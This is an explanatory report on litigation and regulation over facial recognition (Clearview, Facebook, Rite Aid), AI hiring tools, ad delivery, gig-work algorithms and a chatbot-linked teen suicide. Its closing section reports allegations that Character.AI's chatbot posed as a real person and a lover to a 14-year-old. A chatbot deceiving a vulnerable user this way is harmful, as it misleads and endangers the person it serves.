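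Judge Toor also had to decide whether collecting images of faces could be an unfair trade practice. One test is whether a practice offends an established public policy, and she found such a policy in court decisions on invasion of privacy, including the federal appeal ruling on Facebook's face tagging. The state could therefore pursue an invasion of privacy under consumer law. To prove deception, it had to identify particular statements. In its privacy policy, for example, Clearview told the public that they could ask the company to erase their data. The state argued that this right came from the GDPR and that most Americans did not have it. The state also disputed Clearview's claims about its accuracy and about cases it had helped the New York police solve.

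The judge dismissed a third charge, that Clearview had acquired personal data by fraud. She compared its copying to secretly taking an item from a shop, which may be theft but is not fraud because the thief does not lie.

Vermont's first lawsuit against Clearview AI never went to trial. In December 2023 Judge Toor refused to rule on unfairness from the documents alone because technology and social norms were changing too quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vermont Loses Summary Judgment Bid in Clearview Privacy Case* (2023). A court later dismissed the case because the state had filed it in the wrong county. Donovan's successor, Charity Clark, refiled it in April 2025 in the county where the attorney general officially resides, according to the Vermont Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI* (2025).

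Clearview now argued that no Vermont court had power over it. It had not raised this argument in its 2020 motion, and a defendant who omits it at that stage normally loses it, so starting again gave Clearview a second chance to make it. Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court accepted the argument in December 2025 and dismissed the case. Under the US Constitution, a state court can try an outside company only if the company has deliberately done something in that state or aimed its business there. Clearview had no customers in Vermont. It had once offered a free trial to a local savings bank and had registered as a data broker because it thought state law required it to, but the judge found neither sufficient. He also discounted the presence of Vermonters' faces in the database, because that connection would end whenever a person moved away.

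Judge Richardson contrasted this with a case in which Vermont's highest court had allowed the state to sue Meta. More than 29,000 Vermont teenagers use Meta's Instagram every day, and the company had studied them to sell advertising. On this reasoning, a state will find it harder to sue a company that never deals with the residents it records than one that does. A suit under a Vermont copy of BIPA would have faced the same obstacle, because the obstacle did not come from consumer law. The ACLU could sue in Illinois because Clearview had done business there, including with the Chicago police.

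### Fines that nobody has collected

European regulators could apply the GDPR to a company with no office in the EU if its use of data related to monitoring the behaviour of people there. Fortune (2021) reported that in May 2021 campaign groups including noyb and Privacy International complained about Clearview to the authorities in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom. Clearview had no European base and therefore no lead authority, so each country could act on its own.

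France ordered Clearview to delete its data in December 2021, fined it €20 million in October 2022 for failing to do so, and added €5.2 million in May 2023, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. Fortune (2024) reported that the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024 and warned that companies working with Clearview risked heavy fines too. These penalties total €95.7 million, or a little over €100 million with the British fine of £7.5 million.

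The Greek case began when Marina Zacharopoulou asked Clearview in March 2021 what data it held on her. She then complained together with the campaign group Homo Digitalis, according to Biometric Update's *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*. In Austria an individual also complained, but the authority told Clearview to delete only that person's data and imposed no fine or general ban, according to Biometric Update. The complainants and the law were much the same in both cases, so the different outcomes must come largely from the authorities.

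Clearview has not paid the fines. It did not contest most of the decisions, according to the CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. Solomon (2025), an investigative outlet, found no sign that it had deleted Europeans' data. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update, and in practice he has been right so far. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU, so there is little for an authority to seize, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' fines. In 2025 an Italian data protection commissioner was still working with US authorities to serve the company with notice of the 2022 fine, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*.

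Data protection authorities have had more success against Clearview's customers, whom they can reach. Sweden's authority fined the national police in 2021 for using Clearview. Noyb has filed a criminal complaint, because criminal law can apply to individual managers and to anyone who travels to Europe. The Dutch authority has said it will investigate whether it can fine Clearview's managers personally, according to PPC Land.

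### The dispute over British jurisdiction

Clearview appealed only in the United Kingdom. The Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, had fined it in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview argued that its customers were foreign police and security agencies or their contractors, and that British law does not regulate their work. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, accepted this argument and ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction.

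The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reversed this decision in October. The tribunal held that the exemption for state activities did not cover a private company merely because its customers were foreign states. It also read "monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting people's data for possible later use, even if nobody is watching them. The law also applies when a company's processing relates to monitoring by its customers. In December, the tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

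The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not given judgment by early December. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the court must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its processing relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether work for foreign states is exempt. Privacy International, which joined the case on the regulator's side, argues that the appeal must fail if the answer to the first question is yes. Clearview told the court that its product does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. In the French case, Clearview has said it cannot tell which people in its database live in France, and it would presumably have the same trouble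 with UK residents.

If the regulator wins, the First-tier Tribunal will still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and should pay. The Upper Tribunal's reasoning is nearly the reverse of Judge Richardson's in Vermont. Both cases involved a New York company that held photographs of people who lived elsewhere. British law applies based on whose behaviour the data reveals, while American courts consider what the company did in the state. So far, the broader British rule has brought in no more money than Vermont's lawsuit.

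### Facebook's face tagging

From 2011 Facebook compared the faces in newly uploaded photographs with stored templates of its users' faces and suggested whom to tag. Illinois users sued under BIPA in 2015 because the company had made the templates without written consent. Facebook argued that the users had suffered no real injury. In 2019 the federal appeal court in San Francisco held, in *Patel v. Facebook*, that making a face template without consent invades a person's private affairs, so the class had standing to sue. With a trial approaching, Facebook offered $550 million. Judge James Donato questioned whether this was enough, and the company added $100 million. When he approved the settlement in February 2021, he expected each of about 1.6 million claimants to receive at least $345. Facebook also agreed to delete the class members' templates unless they consented.

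Texas has a biometric law too, but only the attorney general can enforce it. It requires a company to tell people and get their consent, which need not be in writing, before it captures their faceprints for a commercial purpose. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in February 2022, three months after Meta announced that it would close the face recognition system and delete more than a billion templates, so Texas had little left to stop. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years without admitting wrongdoing. The money went to the state, and Texan users received no payments like those Illinois users had received.

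The FTC had already dealt with face tagging in July 2019, as a small part of a case about Facebook's privacy promises. It had no biometric law to enforce. Instead, it alleged that Facebook had misled users in 2018 by telling them they would have to turn face recognition on, when it was already on for tens of millions of them. An accurate description of the same setting would have answered that charge. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the federal ban on deceptive practices. It could fine Facebook because a 2012 settlement of an earlier privacy case had put the company under an order not to mislead users. Facebook paid $5 billion, mostly for other conduct, such as letting outside apps collect the data of users' friends. It also had to get users' express consent before using face recognition in ways that went materially beyond what it had told them.

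So the claims against Facebook concerned a missing signature in Illinois, missing consent in Texas and a misleading description in Washington. In another deception case, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay $25 billion after officials proved at trial that it had lied about its data privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That case was not about face tagging.

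### Rite Aid and the duty to test

The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was mainly about mistaken identifications, whereas the complaints against Clearview and Facebook were mostly about collecting face data without permission. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other trouble. The FTC alleged that the company never properly tested the system's accuracy and let staff add blurred, low-quality pictures to the watchlist. One person's entry produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops around the country in five days. False matches led staff to follow customers, search them or call the police. The alerts were more likely to be wrong in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones.

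A customer whom staff had wrongly accused could have sued for discrimination, but would have had to show how the software treated other people. The FTC could get the company's records and consider the incidents together. It treated the false alerts as an unfair practice under federal consumer law.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security in its shops for five years and made it delete the images and the algorithms built from them. If it uses an automated biometric system for security again, it must test the system before introducing it and at least once a year afterwards, in conditions like those in the shops. It must also check whether errors vary by race, sex, age or disability, train the staff who handle alerts, tell people when it adds them to a watchlist and answer their complaints. If it cannot control the risks, it must switch the system off. No individual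 complainant under BIPA could have obtained this, because a company can comply with BIPA by getting consent, even if its system hardly works.

The table compares the cases. Regulators issued decisions in some of them. In the others, the companies settled or judges dismissed the claims before any complainant had to prove the case at trial.

| Complainant | Law | What the complainant had to prove | Remedy sought | Result by December 2026 |
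|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU and other groups v. Clearview | BIPA | Faceprints taken without notice and written consent | Deletion, an end to collection without consent | Nationwide ban on private customers, five-year limits in Illinois |
| National class v. Clearview | BIPA, other state laws, unjust enrichment | The same for Illinois residents, unfair profit for most others | Mainly money | 23% equity deal, cancelled on appeal |
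| Vermont v. Clearview | State consumer protection law | An unfair or deceptive practice, and business aimed at Vermont | Deletion, restitution, penalties | Dismissed |
| French, Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities v. Clearview | GDPR | Unlawful use of data linked to monitoring residents | Fines, deletion | €95.7 million in fines, all unpaid |
| British regulator v. Clearview | UK version of the GDPR | The same | Fine, deletion | Awaiting the Court of Appeal |
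| Illinois users v. Facebook | BIPA | Face templates made without written consent | Damages | $650 million |
| Texas v. Meta | State biometric law, consumer law | Faceprints captured without notice and consent | Penalties | $1.4 billion |
| FTC v. Facebook | Federal consumer law, 2012 order | Misleading statements that breached the order | Penalty, new duties | $5 billion, consent for new uses |
| FTC v. Rite Aid | Federal consumer law | Substantial harm that shoppers could not avoid | Ban, new duties | Five-year ban, testing duties |

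### What 1,000 faces could cost

The penalty rules in Illinois, Texas and Vermont differ in the rate, who receives the money and how a court counts breaches. Suppose a company captures the faces of 1,000 people in each state, ten times each, without consent.

| Rule | Rate | One capture each | Ten captures each | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, today | $1,000, or $5,000 if reckless or intentional | $1 million to $5 million | $1 million to $5 million | The people scanned |
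| Illinois, before August 2024 | The same | $1 million to $5 million | $10 million to $50 million | The people scanned |
| Texas | Up to $25,000 | Up to $25 million | Up to $250 million, if each capture counts | The state |
| Vermont | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10 million | Up to $100 million, if each image counts | The state |

Under the 2024 amendment to Illinois's BIPA, capturing a person's face ten times costs a company no more in damages than capturing it once. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that in April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied this limit to cases that were already pending when the state changed the law. Illinois courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of an Illinois statute. Damages can still rise if the company passes faceprints to someone else, which BIPA treats as a separate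 breach. If the company also sold all 1,000 faceprints to one customer, the range would be $2 million to $10 million.

Texas and Vermont have no such limit, and neither state's penalties depend on any resident coming forward. In theory, a company should therefore fear the two attorneys general more than the Illinois class, but actual payments followed the rates only loosely. Facebook paid $650 million, or about $94 for each of some 6.9 million people in the class, which is less than a tenth of BIPA's lower rate. The $1.4 billion that Meta paid Texas equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 breaches, in a state of about 30 million people. Vermont estimated that Clearview might hold millions of photographs of its residents. Penalties of $10,000 each for just one million photographs would total $10 billion, about 44 times the company's estimated value, but Vermont has received nothing.

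### How a settlement becomes a rule for others

A settlement binds only the parties and, in a class action, the class. Unlike a judgment, it creates no precedent, so the $650 million Illinois settlement did not oblige any other company to ask for consent. Judge Toor could cite *Patel* against Clearview because it was a ruling on a disputed point, but she could not have cited the settlement in that way.

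Settlements can still affect people who had no part in them, for example through terms that reach beyond the complainant's own rights. Someone in Ohio has no claim under BIPA, but no shop in Ohio can buy access to Clearview's database, because the ACLU obtained a settlement term that applies nationwide. The Ohioan cannot enforce that term, though, and could not have stopped the ACLU from trading it away.

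Past settlements also help to value new claims. To judge whether $51.75 million was reasonable for the Clearview class, Hamilton compared it with what Facebook, Google ($100 million), TikTok ($92 million) and Snap ($35 million) had paid under BIPA, allowing for the size of each class and the company's resources. He also treated the Facebook settlement as a sign that the Illinois claims against Clearview were valuable, which is partly why the people with weaker claims needed their own representative. A lawyer can estimate what a new biometric case may be worth even if no court has ruled on similar facts, and a company's lawyers can do the same before it launches a product.

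This seems to have influenced what Meta offers. When it closed its face recognition system in 2021, the company blamed public concern and unclear regulation, so the settlement was probably only one reason. The evidence from 2024 is more direct. That October, Meta began using face recognition again to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces, and Reuters reported that it was leaving out Illinois and Texas. Those states' laws and settlements had kept the technology from their residents, while people in the other 48 states got it.

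One complainant's settlement can also limit what later complainants get. Because the ACLU had already won an order, the class had a weaker case for another one, and both Judge Coleman and the appeal court counted this in the settlement's favour. Class settlements usually also release claims that nobody has raised, which can include a class member's privacy claims. The release does not stop states from suing, which is a risk for the class. Biometric Update quotes a lawyer as saying that if more states had sued as Vermont did, they could have damaged the business whose value was supposed to pay the class.

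The FTC writes some of its orders with other companies in mind. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya described the Rite Aid order as a baseline for how companies should prevent unfair results from algorithms. The order does not bind other retailers, however, so the FTC would have to prove unfairness from the beginning in a case against one of them. Only a company already under an order risks an immediate fine, as Facebook did. The Rite Aid order has the most detailed testing duties in any of these cases, but the company no longer has shops in which to use face recognition, having gone bankrupt a second time and closed its last ones in October 2025.

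Settlements have had the least effect on a company that can do without the places where it faces legal action. Meta had a great deal of money and millions of users in Illinois and Texas, whereas Clearview has no European customers to lose, and its remaining American customers are the government agencies that the order in the ACLU's case did not affect. New legislation has changed Clearview's conduct more than most of the lawsuits have. According to Hamilton, when states such as California and Virginia passed privacy laws that covered biometric data, Clearview either extended its opt-out to their residents or stopped doing business there.

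## Hiring software, housing adverts and delivery apps

Job applicants, people looking for a flat and delivery app couriers cannot see how a system treats anyone else, and neither could the shoppers whom Rite Aid's cameras wrongly flagged. Discrimination law often requires a comparison between groups, and the company holds the data needed to make it. Some complainants have found a way to make that comparison, while others have left bias out of the case and complained about secret scoring or the lack of a human decision.

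### Selection rates

Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a company, and its software passes 300 of the men and 90 of the women on to a recruiter. The selection rate is 30% for men and 18% for women. If the company set the software to deduct points from women, this is disparate treatment, and the women have to prove intent. If nobody intended the gap, the women can still argue disparate impact. For example, the software may give higher scores to applicants with unbroken careers, and more of the women may have taken time off to raise children.

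A common first check is to divide the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 60% here. Since 1978, US federal agencies have generally treated a result below 80% as a warning sign. The software would have had to pass at least 120 women to reach that level. The check is unreliable with small numbers. If the software passed nine of 30 men and three of 15 women, the result would be 67%, but passing one more woman would raise it to 89%. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the gap.

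The company can justify a real gap by showing that its criterion is job-related and necessary for the business. The women can reply that another criterion would have worked as well and produced a smaller gap. In age cases the company has an easier defence, because it needs only a reasonable factor other than age.

Gaps often come from how a company defines a good employee. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of a company that trains its software to look for people who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work and so are late more often, the software will mark them down even if they are better at the job.

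Intentional discrimination is easiest to prove when someone has written it into the software. In May 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup, which hired people to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. After the software rejected one applicant, she sent in the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview. In August 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 rejected applicants, without admitting wrongdoing. The applicant's test worked because the software applied one simple rule. Changing one detail in an application would reveal much less about a system that weighs hundreds of them.

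### Suing the software company instead of the employers

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who suffers from anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to collect and sort applications, and he says he got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company.

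Mobley sued Workday in 2023, which let him present all his rejections together. If he had sued the employers one by one, he would have had a single unexplained rejection to show in each case. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin compared his rejections to one employer turning down more than 100 qualified applicants like him. She found this enough, with his other allegations, for a disparate impact claim to go ahead.

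Mobley also had to fit Workday into statutes written mainly for employers and employment agencies. Judge Lin decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes also count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had handed it the job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. The EEOC had supported this theory, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

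At the hearing the judge had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Without the agent theory, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if the employers using the software did not know. The theory does not cover every software company. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

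Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday intended to discriminate, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Mobley may ask to bring the claims back if evidence of intent emerges. The dismissal reduced what he could win. Under the federal race and disability statutes he relies on, a complainant who proves only disparate impact can get lost pay and an order to change the practice, but not punitive damages or damages for distress.

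### Fifteen thousand applicants over forty

The federal age discrimination statute has its own kind of group case, called a collective action, which people must opt into. A court decides early, mostly from the allegations, whether to notify others who might join. It examines the evidence later, when the company can ask it to break up the group. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over.

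Workday objected that these people had different qualifications and had applied to employers who used its tools in different ways. The judge said they shared the central question of whether the system disadvantages people over 40. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday had told the court that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected in its system during the period, and that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. The judge did not accept the scale of the alleged discrimination as a reason not to notify people about the case. More than 15,000 people have joined.

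Workday then argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. The federal appeal courts that cover Chicago and Atlanta have both taken that view. Judge Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026, partly because she found the EEOC's long-standing interpretation persuasive (HR Dive, 2026). Federal judges in Chicago would have to dismiss the same claim, so whether the applicants can bring it depends on where they sue. In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal against her ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

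Suing the vendor also let the applicants use California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 the judge let them use the state's job discrimination statute because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The ruling can cover applicants who live and apply for jobs in other states. An applicant rejected by an Ohio company for a job in Ohio could hardly use California law against that company.

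The applicants still have to prove the gap exists, and their evidence looks thin. In June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, so the applicants need their own analysis. On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and refuse class certification for the race, sex, age and disability claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday also says most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

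Workday's other main argument is that there is no single system to sue over. It says that two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on. Applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched one on as from nearly 500 that had not. If the judge accepts this argument, the case will look more like *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, which involved decisions by many separate managers, than like a case about one algorithm. The outcome may also depend on the applicants' lawyers, who she said in January 2026 had apparently been "asleep at the wheel". She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

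### A score nobody knew about

Another lawsuit over hiring software avoids these problems of proof. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in a California state court. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) relies on the statute that Sergio Ramirez used against TransUnion, along with a California law on background reports and the state's Unfair Competition Law. They allege that Eightfold secretly compiled dossiers on applicants and rated their likelihood of success from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). The software allegedly also labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before anyone at the employer had read their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

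Despite its name, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers reports for employers. A company becomes a consumer reporting agency if it regularly gathers or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply reports on them to others. Before giving an employer a report, the agency must have the employer certify that it has told the applicant about the report in writing and has the applicant's permission. The agency must also let people see their files and dispute mistakes.

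Kistler and Bhaumik therefore have to prove that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, that its score is a consumer report and that the company skipped these steps. They don't need selection rates or data on anyone's race or age, because under this statute a secret score is unlawful even if it is fair. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) notes that Congress passed the law in 1970, long before algorithmic hiring. Courts have not settled whether it covers AI hiring vendors, and the answer may depend largely on where the data came from. ZwillGen observes that plaintiffs have so far used the theory against scores that also draw on data the applicant did not submit, such as online profiles or location signals.

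| Case | What the complainant had or has to prove | What the complainant won or could win |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC v. iTutorGroup | A deliberate age limit | $365,000 for the applicants, new hiring policies |
| Mobley v. Workday | A gap between groups, the tool that caused it, and that Workday acted as the employers' agent | Mainly lost pay and changes to the tools |
| Kistler and Bhaumik v. Eightfold | That the score is a consumer report, and that Eightfold supplied it without the required steps | $100 to $1,000 per applicant for a wilful breach, possibly an order to stop |

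Even at the minimum of $100 each, a class of one million applicants could claim $100 million without proving that anyone had lost a job. By April 2026, however, the case was in federal court, where applicants whose scores never reached an employer may lack standing under *TransUnion*.

A victory over Eightfold would not make its scoring fairer, because the company could send the notices, collect the permissions and keep using the same model. Mobley's claim is much harder to prove, but it could force Workday to change what its software does. One tool can break both laws, so an applicant who knew about the score and had evidence of a gap between groups could sue under both.

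### After the federal retreat

President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate impact applies to both the EEOC and the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had already taken down its guidance on AI in hiring, and in September 2025 it decided to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. People whose complaints it closes get a letter that allows them to go to court, but they lose an investigator who could demand the company's records at no cost to them. The EEOC can still bring cases like the one against iTutorGroup, because that company set its age limits deliberately.

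Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted in 2025 that state agencies and private lawsuits would fill the gap. Private applicants have been the most visible. In August 2025 Arshon Harper sued an employer, the broadcaster Sirius XM, rather than a software vendor as Mobley had. Harper alleged that the company's hiring software used postcodes and educational history as proxies for race. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reported that the charitable arm of AARP, the American association for older people, asked Judge Lin to uphold disparate impact for older applicants.

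State officials have used the theory in lending. In July 2025 Massachusetts's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, obtained $2.5 million from the student loan company Earnest. She alleged that its automated lending model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and relied partly on the state's consumer protection law. Some states have also passed statutes on AI in hiring.

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, reviewed 559 US federal court opinions on AI from 2006 to April 2026. Fewer than one in twenty concerned discrimination or bias, while almost one in five concerned consumer protection. Individuals who sued relied most often on consumer protection statutes. The study leaves out state courts and any lawsuit that ended before a judge wrote an opinion, so it would miss iTutorGroup's settlement if no judge wrote one in that case. Yu and Hutson conclude that results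 in federal court depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise.

### Who sees a housing advert

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in selling, letting and advertising homes. On Facebook, the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an advert, and Facebook's software then picks which of those people will see it, largely by predicting who will respond. Civil rights groups and the Justice Department used the Act against different stages of this process.

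In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three local groups sued Facebook over the targeting choices it gave advertisers. They had invented a property company and found that Facebook let it hide housing adverts from families with children and other groups. In March 2019 Facebook settled this and related cases about job and credit adverts for just under $5 million. It agreed to set up a separate system for all three kinds of advert, in which advertisers cannot target people by age, sex or postcode, or limit an advert to a radius of less than 15 miles around an address. Facebook also promised to study bias in its algorithms, but it did not have to change how its software chose which eligible people saw an advert.

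Nine days later the federal housing department formally accused Facebook of discrimination at that stage as well. It argued that even if an advertiser wanted a broad audience, the software would not show the advert to a mixed one if it predicted that some groups were more likely to respond. In April 2019 the researchers Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues published evidence for this. They bought adverts with identical targeting and found that those for supermarket cashier jobs reached an 85% female audience, while those for jobs with taxi companies reached a 75% Black audience.

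The Justice Department took over the housing department's case and settled it with Meta in June 2022. The company paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act. It also agreed to withdraw a tool that found new users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that would bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. By the end of 2023, the difference between the two had to be no more than 10% for sex on 91.7% of housing adverts and for estimated race or ethnicity on 81%. An outside reviewer checked the figures.

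The civil rights groups thus obtained a rule about what advertisers may ask for, and the Justice Department obtained one about who sees the adverts. The Act did not require this division, since private groups can also sue over how a company distributes adverts. Much of the division came from the evidence available to each side. Anyone could see the options in Facebook's menu for advertisers, whereas the housing department had been investigating since 2018 and could demand documents. The groups also settled a few weeks before the researchers published.

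Both agreements were temporary. Facebook's main obligations to the groups ran for about three years, though Meta kept the restricted system for advertisers after that. The 2022 settlement set the court's supervision to end on 27 June 2026. Meta must still obey the Fair Housing Act, but a complainant who thinks its software has become less fair would need a new case. The Justice Department is unlikely to bring one based on disparate impact.

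Private complainants have made some progress with similar claims under local law. In 2023 a Californian appeal court let Samantha Liapes sue Facebook for allegedly withholding insurance adverts from her because of her age and sex. In 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that its software steered adverts for for-profit colleges towards Black users. The group relied on the city's human rights and consumer protection laws, and a judge allowed the case to continue.

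### Couriers and drivers

Zuiderveen Borgesius identified discrimination law and data protection law as the main legal tools in Europe against unfair automated decisions. Workers for delivery and ride apps have tried both.

Deliveroo ranked its Italian couriers by how reliable they were and how often they worked at busy times. Each Monday, booking for the following week's shifts opened at 11 a.m. for the highest-ranked couriers, 3 p.m. for the next group and 5 p.m. for the rest, when fewer good shifts remained. Couriers lost reliability points if they missed a booked shift or cancelled it with less than 24 hours' notice, whatever their reason.

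Three trade unions argued that this punished couriers for striking. They sued in Bologna under the Italian law that implements the EU's directive on job discrimination. The law forbids indirect discrimination based on belief, and the court decided that belief included union activity. Unions can sue under that law even if they cannot identify particular victims, so no courier had to come forward.

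The court ruled for the unions in December 2020 without calculating a selection rate or any similar statistic. It needed only to find that the ranking could put strikers at a disadvantage because it ignored the reason for an absence. Deliveroo already made exceptions for accidents at work and technical faults, which showed that it could consider reasons when it wanted to. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision. Deliveroo had abandoned the ranking shortly before the ruling.

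Italy's data protection authority treated a similar system as a breach of the GDPR. Foodinho, the Italian branch of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, also used a score to decide which couriers could book shifts first. The authority inspected the company on its own initiative and fined it €2.6 million in June 2021. Foodinho had not assessed the risks of the scoring, properly explained it to its roughly 19,000 couriers, or given them a way to contest a result before a human. The authority ordered it to check the accuracy of its data and to guard against discrimination from customer ratings, but did not have to prove that any courier had suffered discrimination. A Milan court later annulled the fine, but in 2023 Italy's highest court overturned that ruling and sent the case back.

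In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million. It had opened the investigation after a courier died in a road accident in Florence and the company's system notified him that it had closed his account for breaking its rules.

Drivers for Uber and its Indian competitor Ola brought their own GDPR cases in the Netherlands, where both companies had subsidiaries responsible for drivers' data. Most of the drivers were British, and they were supported by a drivers' union and a non-profit called Worker Info Exchange. Article 22 generally gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Article 15 lets them request their data and meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

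Uber had dismissed some of the drivers for suspected fraud and said that its staff had made those decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned in 2018 that employees often approve a computer's recommendation because they lack the time or knowledge to question it. The court ordered Uber to explain the dismissals. It also told the companies to disclose more about how they used drivers' data, including Uber's methods for allocating rides and setting fares and Ola's fraud scores.

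Discrimination law would have been of little use to these drivers, because being labelled a probable fraudster by software is not a protected characteristic like race or belief. A right to an explanation doesn't restore a job or lost earnings, so the drivers would need another claim for those. A company can also avoid Article 22 by giving a trained employee real power to overrule the software. This review might have saved a driver whom Uber wrongly accused, but it would not have helped Deliveroo's strikers if the employee applied the same rule.

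Two Uber drivers struggled even to get information from the company. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not given them what the Court of Appeal had told it to disclose.

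## Injuries and deaths linked to chatbots

Unlike Workday's applicants and Uber's drivers, a family whose child dies after long conversations with a chatbot can often read what the system did, because the conversations are still on the child's phone or computer. The family must still show that those conversations caused the death. Attorneys general and Italy's data protection authority have acted against chatbot companies without having to show why anyone died, but the penalties they seek do not go to the parents, who can get damages for the death itself only through a tort claim.

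### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Google had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. Garcia alleged that the app passed itself off as a real person and even as a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

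The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the complainant's facts are true and decides only whether the law would give her a remedy. The companies argued that strict product liability could not apply because the app was not a product. Courts have usually treated software as a service, and they have not applied product law to ideas at all. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat a guide to wild mushrooms as a product, although two readers who relied on it had needed liver transplants.

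In May 2025 Conway ruled that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in it, but not her claims about the ideas or expressions it contained. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that the ruling concerned how the system interacted with users, including its default settings and missing safeguards, rather than the expressiveness of individual messages. So Garcia could claim that the lack of age checks was a defect, but not that a line of dialogue was. This distinction is hard to maintain, because any harm the app did to Sewell came through what its characters wrote to him. Conway answered that the alleged defects had made those conversations possible.

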